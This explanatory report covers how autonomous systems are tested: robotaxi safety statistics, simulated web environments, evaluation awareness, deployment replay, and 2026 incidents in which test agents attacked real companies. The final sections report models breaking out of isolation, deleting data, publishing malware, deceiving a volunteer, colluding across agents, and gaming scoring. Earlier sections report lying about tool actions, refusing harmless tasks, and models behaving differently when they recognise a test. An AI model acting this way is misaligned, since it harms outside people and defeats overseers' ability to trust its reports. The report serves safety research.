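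Some of the reduction has little to do with driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Their judgements about which crashes people would report were subjective, and they had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

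Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems right for the places and years in the data, but the evidence is much weaker for a new city, a freeway or a later version of the software.

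### Faults that appeared only in service

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the way of a bus and moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

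The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations, but none had hit anyone. Shadow mode could in principle have revealed the fault before release if someone had reviewed enough encounters with school buses, because the new software would have proposed moving while the old software waited.

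The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

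In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

People also break this rule often. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations in one school year, mostly by human drivers. But people drive far more miles than Waymo's cars, so the totals don't show which commit more violations per mile. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's rate is ten times the human rate. Even if that is correct, the crash figures would not show it, because illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone counts as crash-free driving.

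Driving on freeways exposed other faults. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways because, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued recalls over closed freeway lanes and over junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, although another report gave 3,871. Waymo said the problem with closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. The company's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it couldn't have revealed the freeway faults.

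In the worst known case of this kind, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by another company, Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. Pulling over is normally a sensible backup policy, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month. NHTSA later found that the company had failed to report the crash fully, which shows that crash statistics also depend on honest reporting.

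### Near-misses and hard cases

Near-misses, such as sudden braking to avoid a pedestrian, happen much more often than crashes, so testers can measure their rate sooner. RAND's method needs about 96 events to estimate any rate to within 20%. If a car has one near-miss every 10,000 miles, testers would need to drive about a million miles to estimate that rate, compared with 8.8 billion miles to estimate the rate of deaths.

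To get from near-misses to crashes, testers need to know what share of them end in a crash:

crash rate = rate of dangerous encounters × share that end in a crash

They usually have to assume that this share stays the same when the software changes. Suppose a new version brakes suddenly half as often. Crashes should fall too if the reason is that it notices pedestrians earlier, but they will rise if the reason is that it has stopped noticing some pedestrians. Testers could tell these cases apart by checking recordings for missed pedestrians, but not by counting sudden braking alone.

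Engineers can also use a single incident to decide what to test next. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). The car was moving slowly, and the child's injuries were minor. One collision is very little evidence of how often such collisions happen, but engineers can recreate it on a test track with a dummy and vary the speed, the distance and the moment when the dummy appears.

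Testing hard cases on a track can greatly reduce the driving needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out like this once in 100,000 miles, and that the car fails to avoid the child once in 1,000 such events. That is one collision per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testers would need 300 million collision-free miles on ordinary roads to show that the rate is no higher, but only 3,000 collision-free trials on the track. They would then multiply the failure rate on the track by the frequency of the event on the road to get the collision rate per mile. This is a form of importance weighting in which the weights are small because the testers staged the event more often than it naturally occurs.

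The reduction in testing depends on assumptions that the trials can't verify. If children actually run out once in 10,000 miles, the collision rate is ten times higher than estimated. The dummy also has to look and move enough like a child, who may stop halfway or turn back.

Finally, estimating total risk requires a list of every kind of dangerous event, and a list drawn from past incidents can be incomplete. A track test based on the first school-bus incidents would have included the bus, its flashing lights and its stop arm, but probably not a remote assistant giving the car the wrong answer.

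## How are software agents trained and tested when the live internet cannot be copied?

Much of what a software agent works on is itself software, which engineers can copy exactly. They can put a code repository in a container (a sealed-off environment on a computer), let the agent delete half the files, and restore everything in seconds. They can do the same with a database or a single application such as a calendar.

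AI developers use such copies on a huge scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam, a language model built for coding and other work with tools, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. The tasks for general tool use offered 1,107 different tools, about 62 per task. For web search, however, Beam practised on the real internet, with one tool for searching and one for opening pages. Neither is meant for buying, posting or deleting anything.

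Acting on the live web is much harder to practise. An agent that books a restaurant table on a real site takes the table from somebody else. To copy the site, engineers would need code and data that belong to another company. They would also need to reproduce the behaviour of the people who run it, such as a manager who stops accepting bookings from a customer who keeps cancelling. Some consequences also arrive long after a test is over. If an email agent wrongly tells a supplier that a contract is ending, a delivery may not arrive a month later.

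### Recorded and rebuilt websites

*Mind2Web* (2023) tested agents on saved snapshots of real web pages and suggested that agents trained on them should transfer readily to live sites. Agents can also learn by imitating recordings of people using computers, a method called behaviour cloning. *ScribeAgent* (2024) trained web agents on recorded workflows like these.

A recording contains only the path that one person took, so it has no page to show an agent that clicks a different link. The scoring can also count a harmless difference as a mistake. For example, ScribeAgent clicked on a text box before typing in it, but the *Mind2Web* answer was to type straight away. Recordings also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 *Mind2Web* tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated solution.

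An agent can explore a rebuilt website freely. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) trained agents on clones of sites such as the used-car dealer CarMax and the ticket seller Eventbrite, where an agent could place orders that nobody had to fulfill. But a clone has only the features its builders gave it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lists what its own self-hosted sites leave out, including content that changes during a visit, personal recommendations and connections to other companies' services.

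*WebForge* (2026) makes generated sites more like live ones by filling them with real product information and adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Like domain randomisation for robots, this prepares an agent only for the nuisances that someone thought to add.

### What happens on live sites

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, because they doubted the success rates of around 90% that some developers had reported on an earlier test, WebVoyager. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the new tasks, an agent based on Claude 3.7 on 56.3%, and the other four agents on about 30%.

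WebVoyager also uses live websites, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of copying a site. Its tasks were easier, and its automatic judge often counted a task as solved when the agent falsely reported success. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A test on live sites can still give a badly inflated score.

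Live results also vary with the software around the model and from one run to the next. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 combinations of model and software reached 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, well below Operator's earlier result. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether scores reported for live tests would stay the same if someone repeated the tests.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) compares copied and live sites more directly. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of tedious web tasks on copied sites and 31.4% of 70 similar tasks on real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The three models ranked in the same order on both, but the top two scored about 1.5 times as high on the copies as on the real sites. However, the tasks weren't identical, and only five tasks separated the top two models on the real sites.

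Purchases and job applications are harder to test live, because a successful agent would really buy something or apply for a job. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem for 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. A person first does each task and identifies the final request to the website's server, such as the one that places an order. When the agent sends that request, a browser extension records and blocks it.

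The extension blocked the final request in all 153 human runs. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 2%. An agent might also place an order by a route that no person tried. The method can't handle tasks with several irreversible steps, and it doesn't show what would have happened after the order.

The best model in these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Both had done far better on copied sites and applications. The scores are dated because stronger models have since come out, but the reasons for failure are still informative. Websites' bot defences stopped many runs, a problem that testing on a cloned shop without those defences would not have revealed. Some agents also refused harmless tasks or gave up just before the final step.

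### Tools and people played by language models

When engineers can't copy a tool, a language model can simulate it. The agent sends a command, such as "transfer €200 to this account", and the model writes a reply that a bank might send. Ruan and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 with ToolEmu, a system that let researchers look for dangerous behaviour without connecting an agent to real tools.

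When a model imitates a tool, its outputs can be inconsistent. For example, an email that an agent has deleted may reappear in the imitated inbox if the model's later outputs don't reflect the deletion. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of a real database to keep track of changes. This makes tests quicker to build, but the language model can make record-keeping mistakes that a database wouldn't.

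*AdvSim2Real* (2026) measured how well training in an imitated web carries over to a real browser. Its agents practised in a world model that generated web pages, then filled in forms in a real browser, where strict checks covered both the submitted values and the steps taken. Training raised success in the browser by 25.0 percentage points on short forms but only 12.6 points on full-length ones. An automatic judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the runs that failed the strict checks, but it still ranked the four versions of the agent correctly.

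Language models also play customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to act as customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

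The researchers combined six comparisons into a score out of 100 for how closely each simulator resembled the human customers. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

A combined score can hide the differences that matter for a particular test. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for talking like the human customers, while the groups of people scored 87.4. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. An engineer could reasonably use GPT-4o to estimate a success rate, but not to test how the agent handles an angry customer.

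Subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's score can't correct for the easy customers, because the error varies with the difficulty of the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Switching the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

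Some simulators start from recordings. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions with a new agent, while a language model plays the original user with the same aims and preferences. In tests on recorded sessions, the simulated user's replies were closer to the real users' replies than those produced by other methods. But the simulated user only asks for what the real user asked for in the recording. It misses new requests that the real user would have made in response to the new agent's work, such as adding a login page after the agent built something unexpected.

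### When the agent notices the test

A language model can also recognise that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently as a result. This is called evaluation awareness, and ordinary robotics has no counterpart to it. A laundry robot's policy may act differently in a simulator, but only because the images and forces differ from real ones. A language model's training data include discussions of AI tests, and the model can reason about who might be watching and what they want to see. Its behaviour can therefore change because of a detail irrelevant to the task, such as a company's obviously invented name.

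The effect on a test result depends on how often the model suspects a test. If it treats a share t of the test cases as tests, then

measured rate of bad behaviour = t × b_test + (1 − t) × b_real

where b_test is how often it misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and b_real is how often it does so when it believes the situation is real. Suppose b_test is 0.1%, b_real is 2%, and the model recognises 90% of the tests. The measured rate is then 0.29%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, its rate in use is about 1.9%, more than six times as high.

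In an update to Petri, its tool for automated safety tests, Anthropic warned that a model may be more careful in a test than in real use. But test results can be misleading in either direction. When Burden and Petrova, in *Deval*, rewrote questions from 14 standard tests as realistic conversations and gave both versions to 22 models, scores rose in some areas and fell in others. A model can also mistake a real system for a test, as happened in several incidents in 2026.

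It is difficult to keep a model from recognising a test. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports that editing the wording of test scenarios made them only modestly more realistic to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, individual messages became more realistic, but whole test conversations were as easy to recognise as before because of their harmful subject matter and unnatural course.

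### Predicting behaviour from real conversations

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI described a way to avoid inventing scenarios at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, let a new model continue real conversations that people had had with an older one. The method has five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
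2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions counts how often it occurs. This rate is the prediction for the new model.
5. After release, the same counting procedure runs on the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

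They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions after the model's release but before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives six of the 20 predictions, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Predicted rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Prediction wrong by a factor of |
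|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

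Across 60 predictions for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the video tests for robots, the correlation is high partly because the actual rates varied widely, from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The method is better at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had previously provoked bad behaviour. On the 13 changes of at least that size where the two could be compared, the new method was right 12 times and the older tests 7 times.

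However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer for eight. This suggests that the method is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but it got one of the biggest changes wrong. Calculator hacking more than tripled, while the simulation predicted that it would almost disappear.

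To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. In a perfect simulation, the rates would have matched those in real use, but they didn't. Most of the large errors therefore came from differences between the test software and the real product, not from the use of older conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since corrected a mismatch that they suspect was the main cause.

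The results on evaluation awareness are stronger. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of examples from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In traditional alignment tests, it wrote in its reasoning that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It also reasoned more often about how its work would be checked in traditional tests than in real conversations, by a similar margin.

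In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Some similarity is to be expected, because everything before the final reply was a real conversation. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had originally taken part in, which is an easier case than a new model continuing an old model's work.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A conversation is easy to continue because it is all text. But if a coding agent edited files and contacted servers an hour ago, those files and servers have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions would risk causing the harms the test is meant to predict.

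Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it much better information. It could consult:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded result if the new model gave the same command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a collection of real commands and replies from other sessions;
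- read-only versions of network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 then had to say which of two endings to a session was real. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This shows that imitated tools can look right to a language model, but not that the predictions are right. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own kind of work in these simulations, it behaved badly at rates similar to those in real use. The harder test is a new model that takes a different path from the recording, which is also when the recorded session is least useful. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives predictions but no later results to compare them with.

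Researchers outside AI companies don't have such logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI says predictions based on the public conversations were worst for technical misbehaviour and misbehaviour by agents, because people now use the models very differently for such work.

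### Making invented tests harder to recognise

Replay depends on what users happened to ask, so testers also need scenarios of their own. Petri creates these automatically. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools, while the model under test responds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) presents two ways to make these scenarios more convincing.

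The first method uses more computation on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts a message or tool reply, and a separate copy of the tested model criticises it for looking like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses whichever of the two versions looks more like real use. In the main experiments, four drafts went through two rounds of this in parallel, and the four winners then competed in a knockout contest.

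To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model one complete test and one record of real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the test about half the time.

| Tested model | Tests judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | Tests judged more realistic, with criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
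| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The other method, DISH, is for coding agents. It runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that the model gets real instructions and tools. In coding tests, this raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, and for GPT-5.5 from 0.1% to 3%. Using both methods together worked best for every model, but the tests were still easy to tell from real use.

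These percentages are rough. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* found that judges favour whichever record they see second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the order changed the average result by 30 to 43 percentage points. The method also lets copies of a model help design the model's own test. A model could give bad advice to keep its tests recognisable, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

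Making the tests more realistic raised scores for worrying behaviour in both Claude models and Gemini but lowered them in GPT-5.5. The realistic tests were also gentler and more gradual. In them, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 had fewer occasions for drastic steps such as emailing a regulator without permission. The score changes therefore reflect different situations as well as the models' lower suspicion that they were being tested. Some of the revised tests also drifted from what the testers wanted to examine, especially with GPT-5.5.

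Testers could also use the extra computation to run longer tests. When the auditor had 235 turns instead of 30 and could go back and try other approaches, the worst behaviour it found was worse than with the more realistic method. Ahlqvist and colleagues think longer tests are the better way to find as many faults as possible in current models, which rarely seem to behave well just because they are being tested. If models begin to do so more often, realism will matter more.

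LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa, replays a real session of an agent's work and adds an invented test request at the end, according to Ahlqvist and colleagues. The agent sees a long, genuine history, and the testers can still choose the difficult part. However, the agent could realize it is being tested if the request doesn't fit what came before.

### What replay cannot reveal

Replay can reveal some new behaviour. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have detected it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and occurred in ordinary conversations of a kind that people were already having with the older model.

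New abilities are a harder case because they change what people ask for. Let P(s) be how often a situation s occurs, and q(s) how often the new model misbehaves in it. The rate after release is

P_new(s₁) × q(s₁) + P_new(s₂) × q(s₂) + …

but replay uses P_old, the frequencies from before the release. Suppose a new email agent can approve payments, 2% of its jobs involve one, and it makes a dangerous mistake in one payment job out of 200. That adds 10 cases per 100,000 jobs. The old agent couldn't approve payments, so P_old is zero for these jobs, and replaying a billion old sessions would still add nothing to the estimate.

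Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllable User Simulation* that past conversations often lack rare scenarios and can't always support tests of new policies, so developers want simulated users they can steer. For the payment agent, testers could combine such users with an imitated payment system. But the imitation would have no past payment sessions to learn from, so it would lack much of the information that made OpenAI's imitated tools convincing.

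Replay also covers little of what happens over a long job. In the main experiments, the new model wrote only one reply per conversation. Simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions in early trials, but those trials don't show what would happen with an agent that works alone for days, where slightly exceeding its permissions early on might lead to a serious violation later.

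Testers can miss rare failures partly because their samples are too small. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the disaster can happen only in the 1% of conversations that mention a bank account. A million of those conversations should contain about ten cases. If the testers pick the wrong 1%, they will find none, just as they would with a safe model.

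## What happened when AI agents in tests reached real systems?

In 2026, several models reached real systems during security tests, and some kept attacking while describing those systems as part of a simulation. This is nearly the opposite of testers' usual worry, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a made-up organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack before they release it, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access,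 but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag.

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times. Between attempts, it got into a machine belonging to an outside organisation, changed the settings and read personal information about one person.

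Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the test. It attacked that company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of live data. In the worst run, it also deleted a user's account.

The test software shut down an internal research model's target machine on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, decided that the internet it had found was a replica, and broke into a company's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

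Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter the firm's live database.

The incidents set off no alarm at the time. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and within a day found three of the cases among 141,006 past runs. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The fourth case turned up in August, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

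The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. In three of the four incidents, the model had first got stuck on its assigned task, so the rate may be far higher among runs in which the model gets stuck and has an open connection.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to think that whatever they found was part of the exercise. The company also saw a hopeful pattern, since the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

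By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models' behaviour as well as the faulty set-up. The full assessment in September identified biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

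The simplest evidence for bias is that fresh copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the same computer outputs differently. When shown each output from the incident by itself, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its steps.

A model can have good reason to trust the evidence over its instructions, even if it starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are fake. If each sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and the signs are independent, five of them lower the probability of a fake to 29%. A defender of the July account could object that the signs aren't independent, because a perfect replica would produce all of them. But nobody can build a working replica of the whole internet, so a model should doubt any explanation that requires one.

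Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence, starting where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without these signs. It stopped using the original route only when told plainly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays. So its view of what was real affected its actions, but it could explain away anything short of a plain statement.

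Acting on a stated belief can be reckless whether or not the belief is sincere. At one point Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing. Even if 5% had been accurate, 1,000 runs with the same odds would include about 50 attacks on real targets. When researchers challenged the model after admissions like this, it stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

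The hopeful pattern from July also weakened. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment the model had recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

These replays start partway through a run that is already going wrong, so a model may partly be continuing what it finds in the record. In the longer ones, another model wrote the computers' replies, and language models graded most of the results. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave only weak support. The comparison with fresh copies avoids the first two problems, so it is better evidence of bias.

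### A real target and a permitted one

Biased reasoning about what was real can't explain the Opus 4.7 incident. When researchers paused the record and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said that it had authorisation. It had taken its ability to reach the company, and the matching name, as signs that the company was part of the exercise.

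A model's belief about whether a system is real is separate from its belief about whether it is allowed to attack that system. A security consultant may attack a real bank if the bank has hired her to, while a student may not attack another class's practice server. Anthropic tested which belief mattered by adding one piece of information to the record just before the model acted.

| Information added | Any contact with the real system | Attempts to change data, get past access controls or scan the system |
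|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Firm message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The first column includes harmless contact, such as reading public pages, so it overstates how often the model attacked. In both columns, telling the model that it had no permission made a large difference, while giving it more proof that the company was real made little, because it already accepted that.

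Yet Opus 4.7's reasoning considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had. The model could evidently work out the right answer, but it rarely considered the question unprompted.

### A replication in which the models were right

A handful of incidents can't show how often such behaviour occurs, so Anthropic built a simulated version. The task could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, on an internet simulated by another model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

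The newer models look much better than Mythos 5 but no better than some older ones. Opus 4.6 scored 21% and Opus 4.7 22%, and versions of both had attacked real organisations. The model running the simulation also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't predict how often the models would behave badly in ordinary use.

The central weakness is that whenever a model did severe harm, it had correctly called the setting fake in some way. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. A model that would never harm a real company might behave the same way.

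However, two explanations fit these runs. A model may conclude that the setting is fake and therefore see no harm in attacking. Or its training may push it to finish the task, and it concludes that the setting is fake because that removes the objection to attacking. Counting how often harm follows the word "simulated" can't distinguish between these explanations, because harm would nearly always follow under either one.

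Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence for the second explanation after an incident of their own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that in simulated copies of their test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows the setting is simulated.

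XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. A lower score in the replication is consistent with either explanation.

### When the internet connection was deliberate

AISI's own incident, in July 2026, helps test Anthropic's first explanation because the institute had given the agents internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it wanted them to be able to download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

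In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but says that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

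A security alert about unusual data transfers exposed the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The agents had been active since 25 July but went unnoticed because the tests had no live monitoring.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) as affected. The actions varied in severity, so this isn't directly comparable with the rate of one in 23,500, but it shows that a low average rate is a poor guide to behaviour in an unfavourable set-up. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but that can't be the whole cause, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

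OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. They therefore had no rule about, for example, writing to strangers.

An OpenAI model also attacked a real website by accident in one of Irregular's misconfigured tests. The fictional target again shared its name with the real site, so Claude is not the only model to confuse the two.

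### When agents broke real isolation

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search was different. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had cut the agents off from the internet, except through an internal service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

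*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines this incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they tried to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI says most already had the flags they needed, so the attack gained them nothing.

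Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was real and that attacking it was probably outside their task. One paused for this reason, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others refused to take part. Knowing that a target is real and off limits does not always stop an agent, particularly if it accepts permission from someone who has no authority to give it.

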